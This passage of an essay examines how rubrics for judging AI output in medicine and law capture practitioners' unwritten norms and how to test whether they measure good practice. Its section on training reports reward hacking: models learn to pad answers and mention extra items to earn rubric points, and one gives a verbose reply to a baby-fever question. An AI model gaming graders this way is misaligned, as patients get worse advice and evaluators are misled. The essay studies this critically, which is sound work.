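The instructions may explain some of the disagreement. Clinicians had to imagine the answer an expert would give, then rate the AI's output against it. Two oncologists who rate a letter for completeness may therefore be comparing it with different imaginary letters. Only three of the fifteen clinicians felt very confident about imagining the expert's answer, and eight felt somewhat confident. Their tacit norms remained unstated, so colleagues could not question them.

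An evaluator could have clinicians write down what the ideal letter contains and compare their answers before they rate anything. Their comments on the outputs would also help. In the test with continuing education questions for pharmacists, the most common complaint was that an answer left out expected content, and each such complaint could become a criterion.

The experts' approval of the tool is also weaker than it sounds. Cornelisse and colleagues counted the experts as agreeing once nobody raised a substantial objection, and they acknowledge that silence or deference can be mistaken for agreement this way. All the experts were also investigators on the study.

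### Whose norms count

Evaluators can raise agreement by choosing graders who think alike. For example, all the clinicians who tried the ten-point tool had trained in Australia. Evaluators should therefore decide whose judgments to include before they measure agreement.

**Specialty.** Suppose nine hospital consultants and one family doctor vote on whether a summary must give the reason for every change of dose. The consultants may outvote her nine to one, although she is the one who has to act on the summary. Her vote should outweigh theirs on what the reader needs, but a consultant in the relevant specialty probably knows best whether the dose was right. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed more or less when they graded within their own specialty, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the conversations that physician graded.

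Norms can differ between countries. A panel from London might unanimously require a scan that a rural Kenyan clinic can't provide. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* used six family physicians with 10 to 16 years' experience practising in Kenya, and its rubric covered whether an answer took account of culture, region and available resources. Yang (2026) reviews how people evaluate language models in health care and doubts that a single universal standard is adequate. Some legal norms are even more local. For example, one lawyer's checking procedure in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) includes the formatting standards of the particular firm or client.

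**Seniority.** A partner decides whether a memo leaves the firm, so her view should carry the most weight on that question. But an associate who files documents every week may know better what the court's clerks will reject. Senior doctors have seen more go wrong, though some of what they learned may be out of date. If the evaluator records each grader's experience, she can at least check whether a disagreement is between senior and junior graders.

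Patients and clients may want something that practitioners think is bad for them. A distressed person may want a chatbot to agree that her family is against her, while a psychiatrist would want it to be more careful. Practitioners may also disagree among themselves about the norm here. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), which looks beyond users' preferences in judging emotional support, two experts agreed well on whether replies soothed the user (kappa 0.80), but much less on whether replies endorsed what the user said (kappa 0.40, confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64).

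The law already divides some authority between practitioners and the people they serve. In Britain, the risks a doctor must mention depend partly on the patient's circumstances, and in the United States, clients set the objectives of their case. Evaluators can follow this division by asking patients and clients what they want from the work and asking practitioners whether it is safe and competent. A client may insist on a blunter letter than her lawyer would like, but she can't waive the rule against citing invented cases, because it also protects the court and the other side.

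When two groups of raters still disagree, it is better to report their scores separately than to average them. If patients give a reply 9 out of 10 and doctors give it 3 because it could delay treatment for a heart attack, the average of 6 would make a dangerous reply look mediocre.

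## Using language models to supply and apply unwritten norms

Interviews, workshops and panels take hours of practitioners' time, so evaluators would like language models to do some of the work. If models already follow unwritten norms without being told them, evaluators have less to elicit. Models might also write the criteria that practitioners leave out, or apply criteria as a practitioner would. A model may do one of these well and another badly.

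### Whether models already follow unstated requirements

A hospital that sets up an AI system to write discharge summaries gives it a prompt, a set of written instructions that applies to every patient. The system may list pending tests even if the prompt doesn't mention them.

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models fill such gaps. They used three tasks (explaining computer code, giving travel advice and describing products for sale) and collected 20 plausible requirements for each. For example, travel advice should mention any visa rules. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements, in rotating combinations, and a model grader or a short program checked the outputs against all 20.

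Leaving a requirement unstated lowered the share of outputs that met it by an average of 22.6 percentage points across GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3. But in 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. How often this happened varied a lot with the kind of requirement.

| Kind of requirement | Cases in which models almost always met it unstated |
|---|---|
| Format | 70.7% |
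| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every request | 53.2% |
| Applies only under certain conditions | 22.9% |

The last row matters most for doctors and lawyers, because many of their norms, such as naming pending tests, are conditional. The 22.9% is probably too generous, since the model grader had instructions to mark a requirement as met whenever it didn't apply.

The rate at which a model met a requirement also varied more than twice as much across prompts when the requirement was unstated. Updates could make models worse. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write skimmable text. A hospital that finds that its system names pending tests this month should check again after the next update.

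Putting every norm in the prompt can also make models miss more of them. When a prompt stated a single requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 requirements in one prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them on average and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones can probably handle longer lists.

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with health questions from HealthBench and with lesson plans. One health requirement was to list the most critical conditions to rule out first. Across both tasks, models met stated requirements 83.6% of the time and unstated ones 59.5% of the time. In just 25.1% of cases, they met an unstated requirement almost always.

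None of this directly measures professional norms. GPT-4o proposed most of the requirements in the three original tasks and extracted the rest from existing prompts, and practitioners might have named other requirements.

Yang and colleagues also work out how many outputs someone must read to discover that a model is breaking an unstated requirement. Let *a* be the chance that the requirement applies to a given output, *b* the chance that the model then breaks it, and *c* the chance that the reader notices. To have a 95% chance of noticing at least one breach, she must read

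N = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − abc)

outputs, if they are independent. About 40% of patients leave hospital with a test pending. If a model failed to mention the test for a quarter of those patients, and a doctor noticed half of these omissions, then abc = 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.05. She would have to read 59 summaries. A developer who tries a new prompt on ten patients and finds nothing wrong has learned little about this norm.

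### Newer models on harder cases

Two benchmarks from 2026 tested more recent models. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested AI agents on 205 requests to carry out on a simulated iPhone. In one, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The agent should realise that each person would hear only one stereo channel, and that the sound balance is set towards the right ear. The user mentions neither problem, but the agent can find both by checking the phone's settings.

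An agent passed a scenario only if it met every criterion. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of scenarios, although on average it met 72.7% of a scenario's criteria. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5 passed 44.9%, GPT-5.1 passed 20.5% and GPT-5.2 passed 33.7%.

These pass rates don't show how often models fail ordinary requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. The agents also could not ask the user questions, which the lawyers in Cheong's workshops most wanted a chatbot to do.

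*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) covers work closer to medicine and law. Its 223 tasks include contract negotiations and clinical pharmacy problems. The model has to work out for itself what kind of problem it faces. One task is to write a performance improvement plan for a difficult engineer. According to the file, he once sued an employer for wrongful termination, and he alone runs three critical systems that he has barely documented.

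A manager who reads the file carefully would realise that the plan could become evidence in a lawsuit. The plan should therefore set only goals the engineer can meet alone, because he could blame his colleagues if he missed a goal that depended on them. It should also require him to document the systems before he leaves. Every frontier model wrote a conventional plan with collaborative goals and scored zero.

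Each task has five mandatory criteria, and a response that fails any of them gets no points. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, passing 27.9% of tasks. On the tasks it failed, it met about 60% of the criteria for depth and thoroughness. A rubric that only added up points would have given these responses substantial credit.

The low pass rate partly results from strict scoring. A model that met each mandatory criterion 77.5% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 28% of tasks with five such criteria (0.775⁵). Maloo has no human results for comparison. Physicians who answered the ClinConsensus cases met only a third of other physicians' criteria, so experienced managers might also fail many of the Maloo tasks.

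| Benchmark | Models tested | Best three |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit Intelligence | GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and seven open-weight models | GPT-5.2-pro 48.3%, GPT-5 44.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 39.5% |
| KWBench | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 in two settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and eleven others, including GLM-5 Turbo, Kimi K2.5 and versions of Qwen 3.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 27.9%, GPT-5.4 21.1%, GLM-5 Turbo 20.4% |

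Models released since then may do better on both, but the results are reason enough to test for a norm rather than assume that any capable model will follow it.

### Whether models can write the criteria

The simplest way to get criteria from a model is to show it the task and ask for a list. RubricBench, a 2026 benchmark, tests how useful such lists are. It has 1,147 requests, each with human-written criteria and two responses, one of which people preferred. A model grader uses a set of criteria to choose between the two responses.

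Deng, Huang and Zhao (2026), in *From Cases to Criteria*, cite RubricBench's finding that graders are about 27 percentage points more accurate with criteria written by people than with criteria written by models. In their own experiment on RubricBench, a grader using criteria that a model wrote from the request alone was right 47.08% of the time. Their method raised this to 53.34%, which they say closes 22% of the gap to human criteria. That implies an accuracy of about 75.5% with human criteria, which is 28 percentage points above the 47.08% baseline, or about 60% higher in relative terms.

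The 47.08% is below the 50% expected from random guessing, possibly because the grader often gave both responses the same score and the benchmark counted ties as errors. Deng and colleagues say that the gap persists when the model generates more rubrics. However, RubricBench covers chat, science, coding and similar tasks, so the gap may be larger or smaller for discharge summaries and legal memos.

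Researchers have tried to narrow the gap by giving the model something to work from. Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues (2025), in *EVALAGENT*, have it search the web for expert advice. For a memo on a dismissal claim, their system, EvalAgent, would work like this:

1. A model writes search queries such as "how to structure a legal memo".
2. It rates the pages it finds for expertise and relevance, and keeps the best five for each query.
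3. It answers each query from each page and summarises the answers.
4. It merges the summaries, rewrites the advice as criteria for this memo, and ranks them by relevance.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested EvalAgent on writing tasks, not on medicine or law. They measured the share of human-written or human-checked criteria that also appeared, at least in substance, in the generated lists.

| Source of the criteria | Average number per task | Human criteria recovered |
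|---|---|---|
| Web advice only | 25 | 50% |
| Model only | 30 | 62% |
| Model only, longer list | 60 | 69% |
| Model and web advice together | 55 | 74% |

Web advice helps only modestly. Human raters judged 58% of the web criteria obvious, compared with 78% of the model's own, but they also rated the web criteria slightly less useful (2.46 out of 3, against 2.67). Someone still has to review about 55 criteria for each task and remove the ones that don't matter.

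This approach would probably find the norm about pending tests, because doctors have published articles about it. It is less likely to find a norm that lawyers pass on only in conversation, such as the attorney's tip about opening a sentencing hearing with a prayer.

### Reusing criteria that experts have already written

*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) gives the model expert rubrics to imitate. Before the model writes criteria for a new health question, software finds the 20 most similar questions in part of HealthBench and shows the model their rubrics.

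As a test, a model grader scored physicians' answers to 300 other questions, once with the generated criteria and once with the HealthBench ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43 when the model generating the criteria had no examples, 0.47 when it had randomly chosen examples and 0.55 when it had similar ones, all well below the 1 that would indicate perfect agreement.

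One HealthBench question shows what the generated lists miss. A woman in labour at a small rural health post without a surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. One of the rubric's 14 criteria deducts 10 points from an answer that recommends certain manoeuvres for freeing a baby's stuck shoulder, because a woman in labour could never do them herself.

Any midwife would find this obvious. But the manoeuvres are standard treatment, so someone checking only whether the medicine is correct could easily accept them. The model didn't include this criterion in either of its lists. The closest item was about managing severe complications without trained personnel or equipment, and it appeared in the list the model wrote when given similar rubrics to imitate.

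The model also made the more basic mistake of deducting points for good behaviour. It did this in five of the ten criteria in the list it wrote without examples, but in only one of the 12 it wrote with similar rubrics to imitate. One of the five deducts 5 points if the answer "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care", so a grader who takes it literally will punish safe answers. If this mistake is common, it would help explain why the physicians' answers averaged −0.035 under criteria written without examples, compared with 0.366 under the HealthBench criteria.

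The HealthBench rubric for this question isn't perfect either. An answer gains points for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labour, but loses points for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. A model that matched the physicians' criteria exactly would reproduce this apparent contradiction.

The most similar question doesn't always have the most useful rubric. In an example from Deng and colleagues, a user wants a two-night hotel stay for at most $300 in total, including taxes and fees. The most similar past request is for a hotel at up to $300 a night, so its rubric has the wrong limit and doesn't mention fees. The rubric for a restaurant booking has the missing check, because the total there had to include a service charge.

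Their system, RubricDuo, is designed to find such matches. A model first labels each past criterion with the general requirement behind it, such as "budget compliance", and links all the criteria that share a requirement. For a new request, it drafts a rubric from similar past cases and the requirements that seem relevant. Then, for each criterion in the draft, it looks up past criteria with the same requirement and adds any details from them that fit.

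A law firm could use RubricDuo to carry a norm from one department to another. Suppose the firm's rubrics for injury claims don't mention deadlines, because those clients happened to come in early, but an employment lawyer once wrote a criterion about a deadline nine days away. If RubricDuo recognised that time limits matter in both kinds of case, it could suggest a deadline criterion for the next injury memo.

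RubricDuo beat the other automatic methods in all five settings that Deng and colleagues tried, some of which used HealthBench. In two of the five, showing the model similar past cases, as RubricRAG does, brought its criteria no closer to the human ones than showing it nothing. RubricDuo still did not close 78% of the gap on RubricBench, and it can only reuse a norm that somebody has already put in a rubric.

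### Whether models can apply criteria as experts would

Even when practitioners supply good criteria, a model still has to apply them as practitioners would, and the evidence that models can do this is mixed. In a 2026 study in Rwanda, model graders were consistent and cheap, but they matched local clinicians on only a minority of the criteria and missed demographic bias.

Evaluators can easily mistake a grader's consistency for accuracy. They can reduce its random mistakes by running it several times and averaging the marks. But if the grader always passes a treatment that local clinics can't provide, it will give the same wrong mark in a hundred runs.

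Some demographic bias also can't be detected from a single answer. A chatbot might tell a man with chest pain to call an ambulance and a woman with the same symptoms to rest and see how she feels. To detect this, the evaluator can submit the same case twice, changing only the patient's sex, and have the grader compare the two answers.

In LP-Eval, the evaluation of models' statements of EU law, model graders agreed closely with legal experts overall but missed a difference that the experts saw. To see how both can be true, suppose experts and a model grader each mark 50 statements from system A and 50 from system B.

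| | System A passes | System B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Legal experts | 48 of 50 (96%) | 43 of 50 (86%) |
| Model grader | 48 of 50 (96%) | 48 of 50 (96%) |

A grader can agree with the experts on 95 of 100 statements and still rate two systems the same when the experts think system A is clearly better than system B. This can happen when all five disagreements are about system B's statements. An evaluator who wants to compare systems should therefore check whether the grader's ratings show the same differences between them as the experts' ratings do.

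Evaluators also need to estimate how much agreement is possible. Among the 17 law professors in Nagl's October 2026 survey, the intraclass correlation was 0.58, which is roughly the correlation to expect between any two of them. A grader that perfectly captured their shared standard would correlate at about √0.58, or 0.76, with a single professor. A model that reaches only 0.58 agrees with that professor about as well as another professor would, but still misses part of the shared standard.

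Comparing the model with the average of many experts is better. The 17 professors' average has a reliability of 0.96, so the ceiling is about 0.98 (√0.96). A model that falls well short of that has a problem that the professors' random disagreements can't explain.

The wording of the criteria also affects the result. In Dhole's study, graders choosing between physicians' answers and deliberately poor ones did better with criteria written for the particular question than with general ones such as accuracy and completeness, which both answers often met. But this was a fairly easy test, because a model had written the poor answers to satisfy rubrics for unrelated questions. Real defects can be much harder to find. In the clinical notes, for example, separate checks found only 13% of the sentences that clinicians had marked as misplaced.

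Most studies of unstated requirements use language models as graders, but they differ in how carefully they check the grading. Yang and colleagues had a person review 1,095 of their grader's marks, and the reviewer agreed with 95.6% of them. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter report high agreement with human annotators but give no figure in their main text. Maloo used a single model grader and acknowledges that the benchmark still needs a formal reliability check.

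### When nobody has written the norm down

Language models learn mostly from text. If practitioners don't write a norm down because they find it obvious, a model may not learn it. The model could then break the norm in its own work, leave it out of the evaluation criteria it writes, and fail to detect when another system breaks it.

This is especially risky when an evaluator uses similar models for all three jobs. Suppose a system breaks 20% of the relevant norms, and the criteria omit 20%. If the breaches and omissions are independent, the criteria miss breaches of only 4% of the norms (0.2 × 0.2). If the system and the criteria come from models that learned from the same text and miss exactly the same norms, the figure is 20%, and the system gets a perfect score.

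Several results fit this worry, but none proves it. Yang and colleagues found that, without being told, models almost always met 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing prompts, but only 21.5% of those drawn from an analysis of models' mistakes. So developers had mostly written down what models would do anyway. However, requirements drawn from models' mistakes are bound to be ones that models often break, whether or not anybody has written them down.

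KWBench tested 16 models on 223 tasks, and 107 of the tasks were not passed by any model, so even pooling all the models' answers would have left almost half the tasks unsolved. But models had drafted the criteria for those tasks from experts' notes, so they could evidently state the requirements once somebody had pointed out the problem. Maloo argues that models know the relevant concepts and fail to apply them unprompted, but did not rerun the tasks with hints, which would have tested this.

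In EvalAgent, adding web advice to a model's own list recovered more of the human criteria than asking the model for a longer list. So some of the requirements the model left out were already available in writing. An evaluator can find requirements like these with a search, without taking a doctor's time.

A direct test would compare how well models recover written and unwritten norms. Researchers could elicit 100 norms for discharge summaries from doctors, then have librarians search guidelines, textbooks and journals for each one. Several models would write criteria for the same summaries without seeing the doctors' list. If the models recovered 80% of the norms that the librarians found and 30% of the others, that would support the worry that models miss unwritten norms. If they recovered about the same share of both, their omissions would need another explanation, such as a poor prompt.

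The librarians would miss some texts, and unwritten norms may also be harder to think of for reasons other than being unwritten, such as applying to few patients. The researchers could partly allow for this by comparing norms that apply about equally often.

Until someone runs such a test, it is safer to use a model's list only as a supplement to one practitioners have already written. Practitioners may notice requirements missing from both lists only when they see flawed work.

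## Testing whether the criteria measure good practice

To find out whether work that scores well is good work, an evaluator has to compare the scores with something outside the rubric. Without that comparison, she may not know, even if she has interviewed the right people, worded every criterion clearly and found that independent graders agree. She can make the comparison in four main ways.

| Test | What goes in | What would count against the criteria |
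|---|---|---|
| Coverage | High-scoring outputs, read by practitioners who had no part in writing the rubric | They reject some for reasons that the rubric misses |
| Discrimination | The same tasks, done by senior and junior practitioners | Juniors score as well as seniors, or better |
| Planted errors | Pairs of outputs that differ by one serious error | Both outputs get the same score |
| Prediction | Scores, and a record of what happened afterwards | Low-scoring work causes no more harm, complaints or corrections than high-scoring work |

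### Coverage

To run the coverage test on a rubric for discharge summaries, the evaluator could give 60 high-scoring summaries and the matching patient records to family doctors who have never seen the rubric. She would mix in some low-scoring summaries so that the doctors can't assume they are all good. For each summary, the doctors would say whether they would accept it from a colleague and, if not, why.

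The reasons experts give for their judgments show what to fix. If a doctor rejects a summary because it doesn't explain a change of dose, and no criterion mentions doses, the rubric has a gap. If a criterion covers this but is worth only 2 points out of 100, its weight is too low. If the grader wrongly marked that criterion as met, the fault is in the grading.

A doctor may also accept a summary that scored badly, which suggests that the rubric includes an unnecessary requirement. *CLR-voyance* (2026) trained a model to help with decisions about inpatients. Reviewers found that a few of its criteria referred to later events in the patient's case, so a sensible answer based on what doctors knew at the time could fail those criteria.

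If the doctors reject none of the 60 summaries, the true rejection rate could still be about 5%, because at that rate they would accept all 60 about one time in twenty (0.95⁶⁰ is 4.6%).

Nobody appears to have published this test with practising doctors or lawyers. A cheaper check compares the rubric with documents. In *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026), a language model reviews the source material and adds a criterion for every symptom, treatment or warning missing from the draft rubric. This check finds only written norms.

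The procedure also merges related criteria to keep the total at 20 or fewer, which is risky because graders tend to give credit when an answer meets only part of a criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined 53,447 cases in which a model grader gave credit that three stronger models all refused. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of the criterion.

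### Seniors and juniors

Medical educators have run the discrimination test on checklists for human doctors. In 1999, Brian Hodges and colleagues had medical students, trainee family doctors and experienced family doctors interview actors who played patients. The experienced doctors did better than the others on examiners' overall ratings but worse on the checklist. One likely explanation is that they went straight to the questions that mattered, while the checklist gave credit for asking many questions.

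A rubric with 30 small criteria could penalise a senior lawyer's two-page memo in the same way. But senior lawyers don't always do better work, because an associate who writes memos every week may be better at it than a partner who stopped years ago. The evaluator should also have other lawyers compare the memos without knowing who wrote them. If the rubric scores the associates' memos higher but these lawyers prefer the partners', the rubric is probably wrong. If the lawyers also prefer the associates' memos, seniority was a bad measure of quality.

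The large AI rubrics seem to have no published test of this kind. Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer their cases, but most of the physicians were residents, so we can't tell from the scores whether seniority helps. In the nearest result from law, lawyers scored AI outputs constructed to differ in quality, and rubrics recovered the intended order little better than chance.

### Planted errors

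In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the planted-error test on three medical benchmarks, including HealthBench. One language model answered the questions, and another inserted a single error into each answer without using the rubric. Each error belonged to one of 13 types that a clinical panel had reviewed, such as a wrong dose, an unsafe drug combination or a missing safety step.

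The scores often stayed the same. In one example, an answer with a dose a hundred times too high got the same score as the safe original. Rubrics worked best when a criterion named the fact that the error changed, and worse when nobody had anticipated the error. An answer can meet a criterion such as "recommends paracetamol" whatever dose it gives.

A second experiment shows how much a rubric's ability to tell correct answers from false ones depends on criteria that check facts. Farrow and colleagues compared 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers, counting 1 for each pair in which the correct answer scored higher and ½ for each tie. On the hardest pairs, a detailed rubric averaged 0.792. Without its fact-checking criteria, it averaged 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. The correct answer therefore scored higher in about 47% of these pairs (0.662 − 0.39 ÷ 2), down from 77%.

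A planted error is a fair test only if it matters. Twelve reviewers, five of them doctors, assessed 117 pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of pairs, barely more than the 68% or so expected by chance if each answered only yes or no. On the same assumption, both reviewers thought the error mattered in 76 pairs, and at least one did in 112. Most of the errors were therefore probably serious, but the reviews don't reliably show which ones weren't.

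Farrow and colleagues caught some of the missed errors by adding criteria for known error types or checking claims against retrieved documents. Both methods also flagged original answers, and adding criteria works only for errors that somebody has thought of.

Nobody appears to have tested a legal rubric by planting errors, although it would be easy to change "nine days" to "ninety days" in a good memo and score it again. A rubric that passed this test might still miss defects that lawyers would notice, since the checks on clinical notes found most planted defects but few of those that clinicians noticed.

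### What happens afterwards

The most convincing test is whether low-scoring summaries lead to more harm later, but it is also the hardest to run because serious harm is rare. Suppose 1% of low-scoring summaries and 0.5% of high-scoring ones lead to a complaint. An evaluator would need about 4,700 summaries in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the evaluator instead measured how many summaries led the family doctor to phone to correct or clarify something, and the rates were 20% and 10%, about 200 in each group would be enough.

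The groups also need similar patients. People with complicated illnesses get longer summaries and are harmed more often, so a rubric that rewards length could seem to be a poor predictor of safety even if longer summaries help.

No study appears to have linked rubric scores to harm to patients or clients. The nearest medical result is the weak correlation (−0.15) between defects in AI-drafted notes and clinicians' satisfaction. Regulators' records might supply better outcome data. Tobey and colleagues describe an analysis of roughly 1,000 AI-enabled medical devices, in which many recalls came within a year of clearance and most devices recalled by public companies had never been clinically tested. In law, outcome data could come from missed deadlines, rejected filings and malpractice claims, but firms have little reason to share them.

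### What an overall score hides

A rubric could pass all these tests on average and still fail on the cases that matter most if those cases are rare. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), a paper in *BMJ Mental Health*, identifies 332 mental health conversations among the 5,000 in HealthBench. Of these, about 89 (26.8%) concern postpartum depression, 15 (4.5%) suicidal crisis, 5 (1.5%) eating disorders and 3 (0.9%) psychosis.

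If a model that normally scores 60% scored zero on all 15 conversations about suicidal crisis, its overall HealthBench score would fall by less than 0.2 percentage points. An evaluator also couldn't learn much from a good result, because a model that handled all 15 safely could still fail in up to 18% of such conversations, at 95% confidence. For a model that handled all three conversations on psychosis safely, the upper limit is 63%.

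The paper reports that mental health scores differed from overall scores by between −0.034 and +0.047 on a 0-to-1 scale. These differences are fairly small, but the mental health average has the same problem as the overall average, because postpartum depression counts about six times as much as suicidal crisis.

A separate count had a similar result. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used a broader definition that included sleep problems and ADHD, and had three clinicians review the candidate conversations. They kept 610, of which 112 concerned mental health around pregnancy and birth and 19 concerned suicidality or self-harm. GPT-4.1 scored 0.483 on this subset with the benchmark's usual grader, compared with 0.48 overall.

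Some newer models scored lower than their predecessors. Kimi K3 scored 0.568, compared with 0.627 for Kimi K2.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.610, compared with 0.624 for GPT-5.5. The scores alone don't show whether the newer models are worse at these conversations or give shorter answers that meet fewer criteria.

The paper in *BMJ Mental Health* recommends reporting results by subject and by type of failure, with human experts' performance for comparison. That would help, but it would not enlarge a sample of 15 conversations, so someone also has to write more of the rare and grave ones.

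### Training a model on the rubric

Developers also use rubrics to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores each against the rubric, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Flaws in a rubric matter much more in training than in testing, because training reinforces any easy way to earn points.

In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had language models write criteria for about 110,000 questions, 27% of them medical. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, first on high-scoring answers by GPT-5.1 and then with reinforcement learning. They report that it scored 69.3 on HealthBench, ahead of GPT-5's 67.2, which they took from official reports.

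The model may have improved at medicine. It was trained on RubricHub's criteria and tested on HealthBench's, which physicians wrote, so it did not simply learn the criteria used in the test. It also scored 83.2 on a second medical benchmark, compared with GPT-5's 80.0.

The model may instead have become better at including the items a rubric lists. Mahmoud and colleagues estimate that 90.2% of the weight in RubricHub's rubrics rewards an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% for avoiding something. For HealthBench the shares are 76.1% and 22.5%, so a model that learns to mention more will score higher on both. Li and colleagues also left out criteria that deduct points, because graders marked them unreliably. In one comparison, this raised the HealthBench score from 63.2 to 66.2.

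To tell the readings apart, doctors could compare the small model's answers with GPT-5's, without a rubric and without knowing which model wrote each answer. They could also count the false statements in each answer and repeat the comparison with answers of equal length. Nobody appears to have done this for the 14-billion-parameter model, but two groups have studied smaller models that they trained on RubricHub's medical criteria.

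Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters and had three strong language models judge the results. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but without it they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The effect was weaker on HealthBench's own questions, but the benchmark score still rose from 21.2% to 30.8% while the judges' overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41.

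In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters. Its score on HealthBench's criteria for each question rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The physicians' criteria assess whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer should not bury the advice to see a doctor in verbose text.

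Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to missing criteria, since it is much easier for a rubric to list what an answer should include than every way it can go wrong. The later paper attributes it to adding up points, which lets a model make up for a missed emergency with easy extras. Keeping the wording of the criteria but giving credit only when an answer met a whole group of related criteria recovered about a third of the loss (8.9 of 28.1 points), whereas making answers 42% shorter recovered almost none. So adding up points matters, but missing criteria could still account for much of the rest.

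Faulty graders are a third cause. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave a bonus to self-praising answers. Training a model on HealthBench with this bonus lowered its score from 42.8 to 36.1, while the same training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

All these results come from small models, and most were scored by model judges, which have their own biases. Li's model also may not have got worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a model that only imitated RubricHub's released answers scored 66.3 on the physicians' separate criteria, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model. The damage came from reinforcement learning, and Li's model was trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning. These results are reason to doubt that Li's model, which scored 69.3, gives better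 medical answers than GPT-5, but they don't rule it out.

An evaluator can check for the same weakness before anyone trains a model on her rubric. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescored them. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9. To test a legal rubric, she could add a list of statutes to a memo and delete the filing deadline. The rubric isn't ready to use if the edited memo scores higher than the original.

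### Keeping the criteria up to date

A valid criterion can become wrong when professional guidance or the law changes. In 2016, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended daily low-dose aspirin for many people in their fifties at raised risk of heart disease. In 2022, it left the choice to patients and their doctors, and advised against starting aspirin at 60 or over. American law changed more suddenly in June 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the 40-year-old rule that courts should defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. A competent memo that relied on the rule became wrong the day the Court ruled.

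Each criterion should therefore have a date, a source and, in law, a jurisdiction. *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark for AI clinicians, generates its criteria from a frozen body of evidence, so an evaluator can trace each criterion to its evidence and review it when that evidence changes. Norms that came from interviews need a review date instead, because practitioners can change their minds without any publication to show it.

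When the rubric changes, the evaluator should give it a new version number and score old outputs again. Suppose a system scored 82% last year under version 1 and scores 74% this year under version 2. If last year's outputs get 71% under version 2, the system has improved and the rubric has become stricter. Rescoring is possible only if someone kept the outputs, as Flathers and colleagues did when they released the models' responses along with the grades.

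The evaluator should retire a criterion only when the norm behind it no longer holds. If every system meets a criterion whose norm still holds, such as the ban on citing invented cases, she can move it to a short list that she runs on every new release. Retired criteria are worth keeping, with the reason and date of retirement, because courts and guideline committees sometimes reverse themselves.

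The spread of AI also changes norms. Some changes are improvements, such as lawyers' new habit of checking that cited cases exist. But practitioners may also come to accept whatever AI usually produces, such as unexplained dose changes. The next rubric would then not require an explanation, and developers who train on it would entrench the omission.

The evidence for this danger is indirect. Some people who graded AI outputs relaxed their criteria as they went along, but that happened within a single session. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that after Polish clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4%. The study was not a randomised trial, and it measured doctors' skill rather than their standards.

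An evaluator can check whether standards are slipping by keeping a fixed set of summaries from before the hospital used AI, along with doctors' verdicts at the time. Each year, different doctors judge them again, mixed with recent summaries and without dates. If the first doctors rejected 20 of 50 and this year's reject only 12 of those, she should ask why the other eight now pass. If family doctors can now see the reason for a new dose in a shared record, she can drop the criterion that summaries must explain it. If they still have to phone the ward or guess, she should keep it, even if they no longer complain.
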